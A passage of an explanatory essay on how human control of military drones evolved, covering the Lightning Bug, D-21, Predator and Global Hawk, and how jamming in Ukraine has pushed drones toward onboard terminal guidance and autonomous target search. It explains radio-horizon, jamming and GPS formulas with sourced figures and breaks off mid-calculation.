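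The US Army Air Forces tried filling old bombers with explosives and steering them by radio from another aircraft. Remote take-off was too difficult, so a crew took each bomber up and then parachuted out. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that one of these bombers exploded before Joseph P. Kennedy Jr., John F. Kennedy's older brother, could leave it.

Germany's V-1 flying bomb had no operator after launch. Gyroscopes and a compass held its course, and a small propeller in the nose measured the distance flown, much as in the Kettering Bug. It had no radio commands to jam, and no control aircraft had to follow it. But it was too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Wilkinson had raised the same objection in 1916, but Germany was willing to hit London at random and sometimes launched more than 100 V-1s in a day.

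### The Lightning Bug

The first uncrewed aircraft with a long combat record was the Lightning Bug, a jet that photographed China and North Vietnam for the United States. It began as a target drone, the Ryan Firebee. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot in 1960, a secret intelligence budget paid for a version with cameras. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) reports that American drones flew more than 3,500 combat missions during the Vietnam War, mostly to take photographs.

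Planners at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska chose each mission's targets and drew up a route. A low-level route typically passed 5 to 15 targets in a series of turns, climbs and descents. Officers in Southeast Asia programmed the route into the drone, and a DC-130, a modified transport aircraft, carried it under a wing and released it in flight. The drone then followed the route by compass, autopilot and Doppler radar. The radar bounced a signal off the ground and used the change in its frequency to measure the aircraft's speed and sideways drift, so unlike the Bug's counter, it accounted for the wind.

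An officer on the DC-130 followed the flight on a chart and could send commands by microwave link. According to Pacific Air Forces' report *Buffalo Hunter* (1973), named after the photographic missions, the officer normally did so only to save the drone or to correct a large error (two to five miles at low altitude, seven at high altitude). The chart showed the drone's position relative to the DC-130, whose position was known only to within 500 yards at best.

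The officer had readings from the drone but no picture, and could not feel it move as a pilot on board would. On one flight the readings showed it diving from 500 feet, so the officer made it climb to 4,000 feet, where a missile shot it down. The drone had probably been flying level. The officer could have worked this out from the readings, because an aircraft diving from 500 feet would have hit the ground within seconds.

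After the last target, the drone climbed automatically. For the final 75 to 150 nautical miles, a second officer, on the ground, took over, steered it to the recovery area and shut down its engine. The drone then descended by parachute until a helicopter caught it in mid-air. A courier jet took the film to a laboratory near Saigon. According to Ehrhard, it took days to get from a request to usable intelligence.

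People thus controlled much of a Lightning Bug mission, but mostly before the drone took off. Urgent changes had to arrive at least six hours before the DC-130 left, and crews found it easier to load a new mission than to alter one heading in a drone they had already programmed. Mistakes made on the ground also carried over into the flight. In December 1972, two missions to photograph Bac Mai hospital in Hanoi were wasted because an intelligence agency had supplied the wrong street address.

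### Why the pictures came back on film

The Lightning Bug's photographs were sharp enough to show individual people standing around a crashed bomber. Ehrhard writes that 1960s data links could not send pictures this sharp, especially from the ranges and low altitudes at which the drones often flew.

A drone flying at 500 knots covers about 840 feet of ground per second. To record a strip one nautical mile wide in enough detail to show objects a foot across, it has to capture about 5 million points every second. With only eight shades of grey, each point takes 3 bits, so the total is about 15 million bits per second. That is nearly 50 times the ITU's maximum for everything an uncrewed aircraft would need to send back. The analogue links of the 1960s did not send bits, but they had a comparable limit.

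Radio could carry small amounts of information from a drone in flight, but detailed photographs still had to come back with the aircraft. In February 1966, the United States sent a specially equipped Lightning Bug over North Vietnam as bait for an anti-aircraft missile. Before the missile destroyed the drone, it relayed the missile's guidance and detonation signals to a crewed aircraft at a safe distance. American engineers used the recordings to build better jammers.

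### Three miles in every hundred

Doppler navigation is a form of dead reckoning. For the Lightning Bug the typical error was 3 percent of the distance flown:

error = 0.03 × distance

After 200 miles the error was 6 miles, and after another 100 miles spent taking photographs it was 9 miles. Pacific Air Forces defines these figures as the radius of a circle that would contain the drone on half of its flights, so the error would be larger on the other half.

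An error of 6 miles did little harm at first, because the early drones took photographs from 50,000 feet or more, where a camera covers a wide area. But air defences shot down 16 of 24 high-flying drones in late 1965, and cloud hid the ground for much of the year. The Air Force therefore began sending drones below the cloud, at 500 to 1,500 feet, and by 1967 it mainly flew them this way. At that height a drone had to pass within half a mile to a mile of its target to get a useful photograph.

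If the errors followed a bell curve, a drone with a typical error of 6 miles would pass within one mile to either side of its target about one time in six. At 9 miles it would do so about one time in ten. The actual results were better. Low-flying drones photographed about 40 percent of their high-priority targets between 1970 and 1972, presumably because many targets were closer to the launch point and because the officer on the DC-130 corrected the worst errors. Pacific Air Forces gives the following reasons for the missed targets, including those of the few high-altitude flights:

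| Reason | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 534 | 1,166 | 2,008 |
| Weather | 559 | 824 | 890 |
| Drone lost | 214 | 627 | 653 |
| Camera fault | 80 | 143 | 216 |
| Not recorded | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| All missed targets | 1,387 | 2,760 | 3,792 |

By 1972 navigation errors accounted for more than half of the missed targets. Commanders still wanted more drone flights. During the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, when cloud covered most of the country, 77 drone missions photographed 632 targets, while crewed reconnaissance jets flew only 12 missions and photographed 49. Drones that strayed sometimes photographed previously unknown missile sites, but General John Vogt, who commanded the American air campaign, said these finds did not make up for the planned targets the drones had missed.

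### Television and LORAN in 1972

In 1972 the Air Force introduced two improvements to the Lightning Bug's navigation. One used LORAN, a network of ground stations that broadcast radio pulses. A receiver calculates its position from the stations' known locations and the differences between their pulses' arrival times. LORAN errors do not accumulate with the distance flown.

The other improvement, in June 1972, was a television camera in the nose. Smaller electronics had made a live picture practical, and the officer on the DC-130 could now steer by landmarks. The drone still recorded its intelligence photographs on film because the live picture was too coarse. Recognising a river bend takes much less detail than identifying a missile launcher, so the operator could take back some of the navigation years before live pictures could replace film.

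Ehrhard writes that LORAN drastically improved the drones' results. The yearly totals don't show an improvement, since low-flying drones photographed 40 percent of their high-priority targets in both 1971 and 1972. But the 1972 total combines old and new models, and the television version was available for only about half the year, so the total is weak evidence about either device's effect.

Both improvements also made the drone dependent on radio signals that an enemy could jam. With Doppler radar and a stored route, it could lose all contact with the DC-130 and still continue to the recovery area. Pacific Air Forces reports that drones usually arrived there on schedule after losing contact. Accurate, inexpensive navigation over long distances became possible only with satellites.

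### The D-21's four missions

China's nuclear test site at Lop Nor was too far away for the Lightning Bug. The round trip from Taiwan was about 4,000 miles, and an error of 3 percent would have put a drone 60 miles off course by the time it arrived. For this job, Lockheed designed the D-21 to fly at about four times the speed of sound and 100,000 feet, with no operator steering it.

The D-21 navigated by measuring its movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers and correcting the accumulated error by sighting on stars, which required no radio link. A B-52 bomber released it over international waters, and a rocket accelerated it until its own engine could start. On its return, it was supposed to drop a capsule containing the camera, film and navigation equipment. The capsule would descend by parachute for an aircraft to catch or a ship to pick up. A crew in the recovery area could then command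 the rest of the aircraft to destroy itself.

Five of seven full test flights succeeded. Ehrhard's account of the four missions over China is very different:

| Date | Navigation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1969 | Failed | The aircraft crossed China without turning back and ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia |
| October 1970 | Worked | The capsule's parachute did not open, and the film was lost at sea |
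| March 1971 | Worked | A Navy ship ran over the floating capsule |
| 30 March 1971 | Unknown | The aircraft disappeared over a heavily defended part of China |

None of the missions returned any film, but only the first clearly failed because the aircraft was steering itself. Once its guidance failed, nobody could turn it around, and it never came close enough to the recovery crew for them to order its destruction. Air Force general Noah Loy described this weakness of preprogrammed drones to Air & Space Forces Magazine in the late 1980s: "you have no control over them except to shoot them down." In 1969 the Americans could not even shoot the D-21 down, because it was over China and then the Soviet Union.

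In October 1970 and early March 1971 the aircraft flew to the target and back as planned, but the recovery failed. A remote pilot would have lost the film too. A link that could send detailed images would have saved the pictures, whether a person or a machine was steering. A navigation error, a mechanical failure or a Chinese missile could have caused the fourth loss. The sample is very small, but self-contained navigation worked over thousands of miles in the two missions whose route home is known.

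### The QH-50 and the radio horizon

Unlike the D-21, the QH-50 had a person steering it throughout its flight. The US Navy flew this small uncrewed helicopter from destroyers in the 1960s. It carried torpedoes to attack submarines beyond the reach of the ship's own weapons. One controller stood on deck for take-off and landing, and another, inside the ship, followed the helicopter on radar. Gyrodyne Helicopters' *Normal Procedures* required the controller to announce each command aloud while a technician monitoring the radio signal confirmed that it was correct.

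The helicopter could not go far, because the radio signals that controlled it travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth's curve eventually blocks them. Over open sea, the greatest distance at which two antennas can remain in contact is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. With the ship's antenna 25 metres above the water and the helicopter at 100 metres, the limit is about 62 kilometres. If the helicopter descends to 25 metres, it falls to 41. Hills reduce the range further, and a weak transmitter may not reach even this far. For a destroyer hunting submarines nearby, such distances were enough. A later project modified the QH-50 to watch enemy territory in real time, which was also possible only while the helicopter remained within reach of its control station.

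By 1971 smaller electronics had also made live pictures possible on very small aircraft. That year the US Air Force demonstrated a miniature aircraft that sent images to its operator by data link, which Ehrhard calls the first of its kind. Around this time American engineers began to say "remotely piloted vehicles" instead of drones, because a pilot on the ground could now hope to see roughly what a pilot on board would see. The horizon still limited how far away the pilot could be, so the television Lightning Bug's operator had to ride in the DC-130, which needed Navy fighters to protect it whenever it flew far enough north over the Gulf of Tonkin.

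## How did satellites make piloting from another continent possible?

Israel did not need to control its remotely piloted aircraft beyond the horizon, because its likely battlefields were close to home. The radio-horizon formula gives a range of about 240 kilometres between an antenna 10 metres above the ground and an aircraft at 3,000 metres, if no mountain blocks the signal. The Syrian anti-aircraft missiles that Israel attacked in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in June 1982 were less than 100 kilometres from its border.

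Some of Israel's combat drones were decoys, which needed no picture. According to Ehrhard, in the 1973 war the Israeli air force sent up American-made target drones that looked like attacking aircraft on Egyptian radar. The Egyptian crews switched on their missile radars, and Israeli missiles homed in on the signals. Israel used the same tactic in 1982. By then it also had the Mastiff and the Scout, small propeller aircraft that sent live television straight to a ground station.

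Live video was most useful against moving targets. Film from a Lightning Bug took days to become usable intelligence, and by then a missile launcher could have driven away. An operator with a live picture could follow the launcher, report its current position and see whether an attack had hit it. The US Navy adopted the Pioneer, an Israeli design, and used it with great success in the Persian Gulf, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Horizon* (1988). But Pentagon officials told the magazine that cloudy Europe was far more demanding for drones than the mostly sunny Middle East.

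### Aquila

The US Army wanted live pictures for a war in Europe against Soviet forces, and it expected them to jam its radios. Its 265-pound Aquila aircraft took off from a catapult on a truck and landed in a net. It flew a stored course that operators could change during the flight. They used its television camera to look for tanks and correct artillery fire, and its laser to mark targets for guided shells. One data link carried all the commands and pictures, and it had to resist jamming.

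Resisting jamming takes up capacity that could otherwise carry images. A common method spreads each piece of data over a much wider radio band than it needs, so that a jammer has to cover the whole band. In an early review, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, listed the data link among the subsystems that were proving particularly hard to design. Problems with the link later contributed to delays, and development took 95 months. The estimated cost of the programme rose from $563 million for 780 aircraft to about $2 billion for 376.

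GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) reports that only 7 of 105 flights in the Army's main trial in Texas completed every step, from a punctual launch to recovery. The operators found 22 percent of individual stationary vehicles in the open, 11 percent of those under vegetation and 10 percent of those under netting. Strikes often succeeded once the operators had found a target, and 10 of 12 laser-guided shells hit stationary targets.

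The jam-resistant link degraded the video, but it is hard to say how many targets operators missed as a result. Even with a perfect link, the camera couldn't see through smoke or camouflage. Its view was also so narrow that test officials compared the search to looking at the countryside through a soda straw, and they thought more methodical operators would have found more targets. Other failures were unrelated to the video. Only 36 launches took place within the required hour, mostly because of equipment faults. The Pentagon blamed much of the poor result on inexperienced troops, while GAO held that the most serious problems were in the system itself.

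The Army cancelled Aquila soon afterwards. By then it had required the small aircraft's link to resist jamming and to deliver a picture sharp enough to show a tank under a net, and each requirement made the other harder to meet.

### Condor

Boeing's Condor relied much less on its communications link because onboard computers flew it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it in the 1980s, when the US Navy feared Soviet bombers that could fire missiles at its ships from long range. Condor was meant to circle near the bombers' likely routes for up to a week and warn of their approach. Its wingspan was 200 feet, wider than a jumbo jet's, and fuel made up about 60 percent of its take-off weight.

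Boeing tested Condor at Moses Lake in Washington State. The aircraft took off from a wheeled dolly that stayed on the runway, flew between waypoints stored in its computers, and landed. Like the D-21, it used an inertial system instead of satellite navigation, estimating its position by measuring its own movements. That estimate was too rough near the runway, so Condor used a microwave landing system there, whose ground transmitters mark out the approach path.

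The computers could also deal with some faults. On one flight a mechanical failure pushed the rudder as far over as it would go. The software moved the other control surfaces to compensate, and Condor landed without incident.

Accounts of the Condor's endurance differ, but even the lowest figure is longer than one pilot could stay alert. Ehrhard gives 60 hours and GlobalSpec gives 51. *Boeing Looking to Market Condor Potential*, an article from the time in Australian Aviation, mentions a flight of 29 hours and 24 minutes, which Boeing said was well below what the aircraft could do.

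A large aircraft could thus stay stable, navigate and land autonomously several years before the Predator first flew. Condor's tests did not show that a machine could find an object or choose to act on it, and they took place over friendly territory. Errors in inertial navigation grow with time and might reach many miles after two days. Errors that large would matter far more to an aircraft looking for a particular house than to one scanning a wide stretch of sea.

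No customer bought Condor, which might have cost $40 million per aircraft. Some officers also distrusted aircraft that flew themselves. At the same time, the Air Force and the intelligence agencies were developing a huge, secret reconnaissance drone that no pilot would control from moment to moment. Air Force officials reportedly insisted that the flying prototype carry a pilot in case something went wrong. The government cancelled the unfinished project in 1992.

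### Getting past the horizon

Satellite control was older than Condor. In the 1970s John McLucas, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, a secret American intelligence agency, watched a Boeing demonstration in which controllers in Seattle directed an aircraft over Hawaii. Ehrhard thinks this was probably the first time anyone had controlled a drone by satellite. The demonstration was meant to serve Compass Cope, a high-altitude drone project that ended in 1977 because of rising costs, two crashes and competition from the crewed U-2. European air traffic authorities were also reluctant to allow an uncrewed aircraft into their airspace.

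The Predator came from Amber, a smaller aircraft designed by the Israeli engineer Abraham Karem. Amber flew for more than 38 hours in 1988. DARPA's *UAVs* lists digital flight controls and satellite navigation among Amber's innovations. When war broke out in the former Yugoslavia, American commanders wanted to watch places there continuously, which a satellite passing overhead could not do. The Pentagon asked for an aircraft that could fly 500 nautical miles from its base, stay there for 24 hours and operate at 15,000 to 25,000 feet.

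A direct link could not cover that distance. At 25,000 feet (7,620 metres), with a ground antenna 10 metres high, the radio horizon is

d ≈ 4.1 × (√7,620 + √10) ≈ 371 kilometres

and 500 nautical miles is 926 kilometres. To remain in direct contact, the aircraft would have had to fly at about 50 kilometres, far above the height at which a propeller works. A second aircraft could have relayed the signals, but it too would have needed to stay aloft day and night. The Predator carried a satellite antenna instead, and used commercial satellites for its commands and pictures.

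At first, the satellite link let the aircraft fly farther while the crew stayed fairly close. In 1995, Predator crews worked from an airfield in Albania while the aircraft flew over Bosnia. But once the signal went through a satellite, moving the crew to another continent added little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so another 10,000 kilometres of cable adds about a twentieth of a second each way.

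### A Predator flight in two hands

By the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Air Force had divided each flight between two crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives its name for the arrangement, "remote split operations". A typical flight went as follows:

1. A local crew at an airfield near the war took off using a direct radio link.
2. About 25 miles out, a crew in Nevada took over by satellite.
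3. The Nevada pilot flew to the area of interest and circled there while the sensor operator worked the cameras. Fresh crews replaced them during the flight.
4. When the aircraft returned, the local crew took it back and landed it.

During the satellite stage, the pilot saw the result of a command only after the signal had gone out by cable and satellite and the picture had come back the same way. Schroer puts the total delay at several seconds, mostly from processing along the way.

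Major Craig Babbitt, who commanded a local squadron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a six-second satellite delay was the only reason the Nevada crews did not fly the entire mission. His figure may be rounded, but even a much shorter delay would have been too long for landing. An aircraft landing at 130 kilometres per hour covers 72 metres in two seconds and 217 metres in six. If a gust drops one wing just above the runway, the pilot has to correct it at once, whereas at 20,000 feet there is plenty of time to do so.

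The local crew's direct link removed nearly all of the satellite delay. An automatic landing system would also have avoided the delay, as Condor had demonstrated. That delay therefore explains why a pilot in Nevada could not land the Predator by hand, but not why the Air Force used a local pilot instead of a computer.

Splitting the flight kept most of the people out of the war zone. Babbitt had fewer than a dozen airmen under him. Newman reports in *War From Afar* (2003) that hundreds of troops doing other military work, who would normally have deployed for the invasion of Iraq, also stayed at their home bases and took part through satellite and computer links.

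Piloting from another continent did not reduce the total number of people much. David Mindell, in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own* (2015), writes that one continuous patrol used four aircraft and more than 150 people. At that rate, the Air Force would have needed over 9,000 people for more than 60 patrols. In 2009, nearly 4 percent of the service's personnel and more than 9 percent of its pilots already worked on the Predator.

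The satellite link also let a distant person choose a target from live video and attack it with the same aircraft. The Air Force test-fired missiles from the Predator in 2001. The larger Reaper that followed had about twice the speed and ten times the payload, and two-person crews controlled it in the same way. According to figures Schroer quotes, American drones carried out 506 strikes in Afghanistan in 2012, or 12 percent of all US air attacks there.

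### Global Hawk

Computers did all the routine flying on Global Hawk, which DARPA developed in the same decade as the Predator, while people supervised from the ground. The aircraft could travel 3,500 miles, circle for a day at up to 65,000 feet and return.

| | Predator | Global Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | Local pilot, by direct radio | Onboard computers |
| Flying the route | Distant pilot, by satellite | Onboard computers, with people supervising |
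| Choosing where to look | People | People |
| Effect of a delay of several seconds | Prevents landing by satellite and makes precise flying hard | Slows changes of plan, but not routine steering |

Automatic flight moved much of the work to programmers. Charles Heber, who ran the programme at DARPA, told the US Senate that designing, writing and testing software had caused more delay than anything else. A software mistake can destroy an aircraft that has no pilot ready to take over. DarkStar, a stealthy drone that DARPA developed alongside Global Hawk, crashed on its second flight in 1996, partly because its software inaccurately modelled the airflow under a wing close to the ground.

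Global Hawk flew automatically but still needed a satellite link, because people wanted its pictures while it was in the air. Replacing the pilot with a computer eliminates only the steering commands, which use little bandwidth, unless the computer also examines the pictures.

### What GPS gave to pilots and autopilots

The Predator was the first drone in regular service to navigate by GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how far away the satellite is from how long the signal took to arrive, but the receiver's clock is slightly wrong, and an error of one millionth of a second shifts the distance by 300 metres. For each satellite *i*, the receiver therefore has

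measured distanceᵢ = true distanceᵢ + c × b

where c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. There are four unknowns, the three coordinates of the receiver's position and b, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

GPS error does not grow with the distance flown. A military receiver in the 1990s would normally have been accurate to within some tens of metres. A Lightning Bug, with its typical error of 3 percent of the distance flown, would have been 15 nautical miles off after flying 500. Ehrhard thinks the earlier lack of cheap, accurate positioning severely limited the Air Force's use of drones.

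A remote pilot needs this because a narrow camera picture shows very little of where the aircraft is. GPS puts the aircraft on a map. It also helps the crew work out the position of whatever the camera is pointing at. Over flat ground, an object lies at a horizontal distance of

x = h × tan θ

from the aircraft, where h is the aircraft's height and θ is the camera's angle from straight down. At 5,000 metres and 45 degrees, the object is 5,000 metres away. Any error in the aircraft's position carries over to the object. GPS does not correct the camera angle, however, and at this height an error of one degree moves the result by about 175 metres.

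An autopilot uses the same position to steer towards the next waypoint. Stanford's *Autonomous Aircraft* describes a model aircraft with a 12-foot wingspan that university researchers flew around 1996, from take-off to a precise landing, using GPS alone. The aircraft had four antennas, one on each wingtip, one on the nose and one on the tail. Small differences between the signals they received showed which way it was pointing and how far it was tilted. Condor had needed an inertial system and a landing beam to do much the same.

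Cheap satellite navigation was therefore as useful to the distant pilot as to the computer, and it made both depend on the same weak signals from space. The Predator needed an accurate position to follow its stored route home after losing its link, and Global Hawk needed one for its whole flight.

### The conditions it relied on

In the 1970s, the US Air Force considered a large drone force for a war in Europe but gave up the idea. Many low-flying drones would have had to send pictures through heavy Soviet jamming. Relay aircraft were unlikely to survive, and enough satellites would have been enormously expensive. After the Cold War, the United States used its drones mainly in places where these problems were much less severe.

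The Predator was slow and, in Ehrhard's judgment, vulnerable to any radar-guided air defence. The Americans lost two over Bosnia within a few months in 1995, possibly to ground fire. Insurgents in Afghanistan, and in Iraq after the invasion, had few weapons that could reach it. Schroer writes that drones developed in this safe airspace lacked basic devices to warn of threats or counter them.

The drones' communications were also vulnerable because nearly all the data passed through a small number of satellites and ground stations. Jamming or destroying one station could have disabled every drone that depended on it. Schroer adds that a single thunderstorm could disable a large part of the fleet. Neither the Taliban nor the Iraqi insurgents could attack satellites, and they did not jam the links enough to stop the patrols.

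Satellite capacity came under the most strain as the number of patrols grew and each picture became more detailed. The Pentagon rented commercial capacity and launched new satellites, each of which could carry more than the Pentagon's entire previous constellation, but demand still rose faster. Predator crews usually left the nose camera off to save capacity for the main camera, so they could not see the weather ahead, and the Air Force lost more than one aircraft as a result.

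Most American military drones did not use these satellite links. In 2012 the Air Force had 215 Predators and Reapers, while the other services and Special Operations Command had 5,346 Ravens. A soldier threw the small Raven into the air and flew it for up to 90 minutes over a direct radio link. The operator didn't have to compete for satellite capacity or wait several seconds for a response, but had to stay within a few miles of the aircraft and keep a clear radio signal.

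## What happens to human control when the radio link is jammed?

American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan seldom met an enemy who could attack their radio links. The American manufacturer Skydio built its small X2 drone to early-2010s military requirements, and the drone transmitted on fixed frequencies. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming shortened its range and broke its connections. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Skydio's staff had warned of this. They visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a successor.

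In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes. That year the Ukrainian and Russian armies both began using large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, reports that jammers shrank in response, from equipment that filled a truck to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. An infantry unit or a single vehicle could now have its own jammer.

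### Why contact usually fails near the target

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a receiver is listening to. Whether the receiver can still read the operator's commands depends on how strong the noise is compared with the operator's signal at the drone. In open space both weaken with the square of the distance, so

J/S = (P_J / P_O) × (d_O / d_J)²

where J and S are the strengths of the jamming and of the operator's signal when they reach the drone, P_J and P_O are the powers of the two transmitters, and d_J and d_O are their distances from the drone. P_J counts only the power that falls within the drone's radio band. The full textbook version also allows for antennas that concentrate a signal in one direction.

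Suppose an operator is 10 kilometres from a target, and a jammer of equal power stands beside the target.

| Drone's distance from jammer | Drone's distance from operator | Jamming compared with operator's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 km | 1 km | 0.012 times as strong |
| 5 km | 5 km | Equal |
| 1 km | 9 km | 81 times as strong |
| 300 m | 9.7 km | About 1,050 times as strong |

The operator can't do much about this with a stronger transmitter, because doubling its power only halves the ratio.

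Real jammers usually cover less ground than this example suggests. They spread their power over many frequencies because their users don't know which one the next drone will use, and trees and buildings weaken the noise. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect an area 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object. At 250 metres, distance alone favours the jammer by a factor of about 1,500, so very little power in the right band is enough to jam the link. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cross those last 250 metres in about 12 seconds, when the pilot needs to make the most precise corrections of the flight.

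Contact can also fail much earlier. Russia has larger jammers too, including, according to CSIS, a strip of them 60 kilometres wide along the border. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that the Russians had placed jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact after launch. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a drone can lose its link when it descends behind a hill or a row of houses.

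A better radio can resist jamming by hopping between frequencies or by spreading each command over a wide band, as the Aquila's designers tried to do. The V-BAT, an American reconnaissance aircraft far larger than an FPV drone, kept working on a Ukrainian test range with seven powerful jammers switched on. Shannon's formula gives the theoretical limit. In a band 20 million hertz wide, with jamming 81 times as strong as the signal, a link could carry at most about 350,000 bits per second. With jamming 1,050 times as strong as the signal, it could carry about 27,000, which is still more than the 10,000 that the ITU allowed for an aircraft's commands. The radios on cheap drones fall far short of this limit.

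### Losing commands, pictures or position

Jamming can cut off the operator's commands, the video or satellite navigation. These use different signals, so one can fail while the others continue.

A small jammer beside the target disrupts the pilot's commands first, because the drone receives them near the jammer. The pilot may still see the drone's video but can no longer steer, approve a strike or call one off. Unless an onboard system takes over the steering, the drone will miss.

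A jammer beside the target gains no advantage from distance when it jams the video, because the operator's equipment receives the video and is about as far from the jammer as from the drone. Video is still fragile because it needs far more capacity than commands, and a low-flying drone easily drops out of the operator's line of sight. Without a picture, the operator can't find or identify anything. If the command link still works, the operator can abort the attack, but has no new information on which to base that choice.

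Losing satellite navigation matters little to a pilot steering by landmarks on a screen, but a great deal to a vehicle following a stored route or flying home after losing its link. GPS signals are very weak when they arrive because the satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 20 kilometres away with the same transmitting power as one satellite would be a million times as strong at the receiver. GPS receivers can tolerate a lot of noise, but not that much. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, from 70 percent to 6 percent during Ukraine's 2023 offensive. No person steers an Excalibur after firing, so removing the operator does not by itself protect a weapon from jamming.

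Spoofing, which uses imitation satellite signals timed to match a different place, is harder to detect than jamming. A jammed receiver indicates that it has no position, so the autopilot can switch to another method. When the receiver is spoofed, the autopilot treats a false position as good and steers the aircraft off course to correct an error that doesn't exist. A drone trying to fly home may end up somewhere else. Kostiuk and colleagues write that improved Russian antennas have made ordinary jamming of satellite navigation largely ineffective, which has pushed Ukraine towards spoofing. The main protection against spoofing is a second source of position that doesn't depend on radio, such as a camera.

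### What runs on board instead

The simplest way for a vehicle to cope without its pilot is to keep going. VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance system for FPV drones, has a mode that holds height, speed and direction. The pilot switches it on when the signal deteriorates and takes over again on the far side of the jammed area. This works if the jammers are along the route, but not if one is next to the target.

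When the radio link is jammed, engineers use machine vision, software that extracts information from camera images. In the most common form of terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software searches for the marked patch in each new frame and steers towards it. Basic versions follow a patch that contrasts with its background. More advanced versions are trained on many pictures of vehicles, which helps them keep following one in cluttered surroundings.

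A person still finds the target and chooses to strike it, and a VGI-9 pilot can also make small corrections while the link lasts. If the link fails after the drone locks on, the drone continues the attack by itself and nobody can call it off. At 20 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away takes 25 seconds to arrive, and one that locks on from a kilometre takes 50.

Terrain matching takes over navigation. A camera photographs the ground, and software compares the picture with satellite images stored on board to work out where the aircraft is. Between matches the aircraft relies on dead reckoning. Even with the Lightning Bug's typical error of 3 percent, a drone that found a match every 5 kilometres would drift only about 150 metres before the next correction. Axe (2026) reports in *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* that Ukrainian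 companies are fitting basic versions to their larger attack drones, and notes that American industry pioneered the technology decades ago.

Terrain matching can bring a drone to a fixed target such as a building, but a truck may have moved since the planners chose it. Planning for long flights is therefore detailed, much as it was for the Lightning Bug. The operator of a Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he received a plan of 15 to 20 pages covering the mission minute by minute. Such routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. In early 2025 the Lyutyi flew parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly steered the final approach. An FPV drone works the other way around, with the pilot flying most of the route and the drone flying the last part itself.

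Software can also recognise kinds of object by comparing shapes in the picture with those in its training data and scoring each possible match. While the radio link works, the result is advice for a human operator. The Ukrainian Saker Scout, for instance, can identify up to 64 types of military target and send their coordinates back to people, who decide what to do about them.

An area search combines all of this, but no person marks a specific object. Someone chooses the area and the kinds of object to look for, and the drone attacks a matching object it finds there. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS* (November 2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, says a Russian drone can be told to find a railway line, follow it to a train and attack the locomotive. A Swedish drone did something similar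 in a demonstration, using a map that a person had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

| Function on board | What a person decides | When nobody can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Following a marked object | To strike this object, seen on a screen | When the link fails after marking |
| Terrain matching to a fixed place | The place and the route | When the link fails, or at launch if there is no link |
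| Recognising kinds of object | Whether to act on a match | When the link fails after approval |
| Searching an area unaided | The area and the kinds of object | When the link fails, or at launch if there is no link |

An area search is the only case in which no person chooses the individual object. Scharre wrote in 2014 that striking targets of opportunity still required a person in the loop. It is now technically possible without one, although the machine may pick the wrong object.

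### How much terminal guidance helps

According to the best-known figures, from CSIS, strikes succeed 10 to 20 percent of the time without onboard guidance and 70 to 80 percent of the time with it. CSIS summarises this as a three- or fourfold improvement, but the ranges allow for anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

The figures are based on interviews, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. CSIS doesn't describe a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Some interviewees make guidance systems, and units may have saved their better-equipped drones for easier or more important targets.

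CSIS also reports that units with guidance need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is nearly the same claim as the higher success rate, so it adds little independent confirmation. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones on average, which is 8.3 at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

The benefit also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, while very skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 percent. Reaching 70 to 80 percent would multiply the skilled pilots' success rate by roughly 1.4 to 2.7. Some of the improvement is unrelated to jamming. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 kilometres per hour moves 28 to 42 metres. Onboard guidance removes that delay from the last part of the flight and makes up for clumsy flying.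 Soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

"Success" is also loosely defined here. Drone crews spoke of hitting within a "reasonable" radius, meaning the drone would probably hit a tank or trench somewhere, but not necessarily where the strike would do the most damage.

In 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry ran a more systematic test of drones from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without help from the pilot. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, according to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026), which relays the ministry's announcement.

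Three attempts are too few to measure reliability. If a drone hits with probability p each time, its chance of passing is

3p² − 2p³

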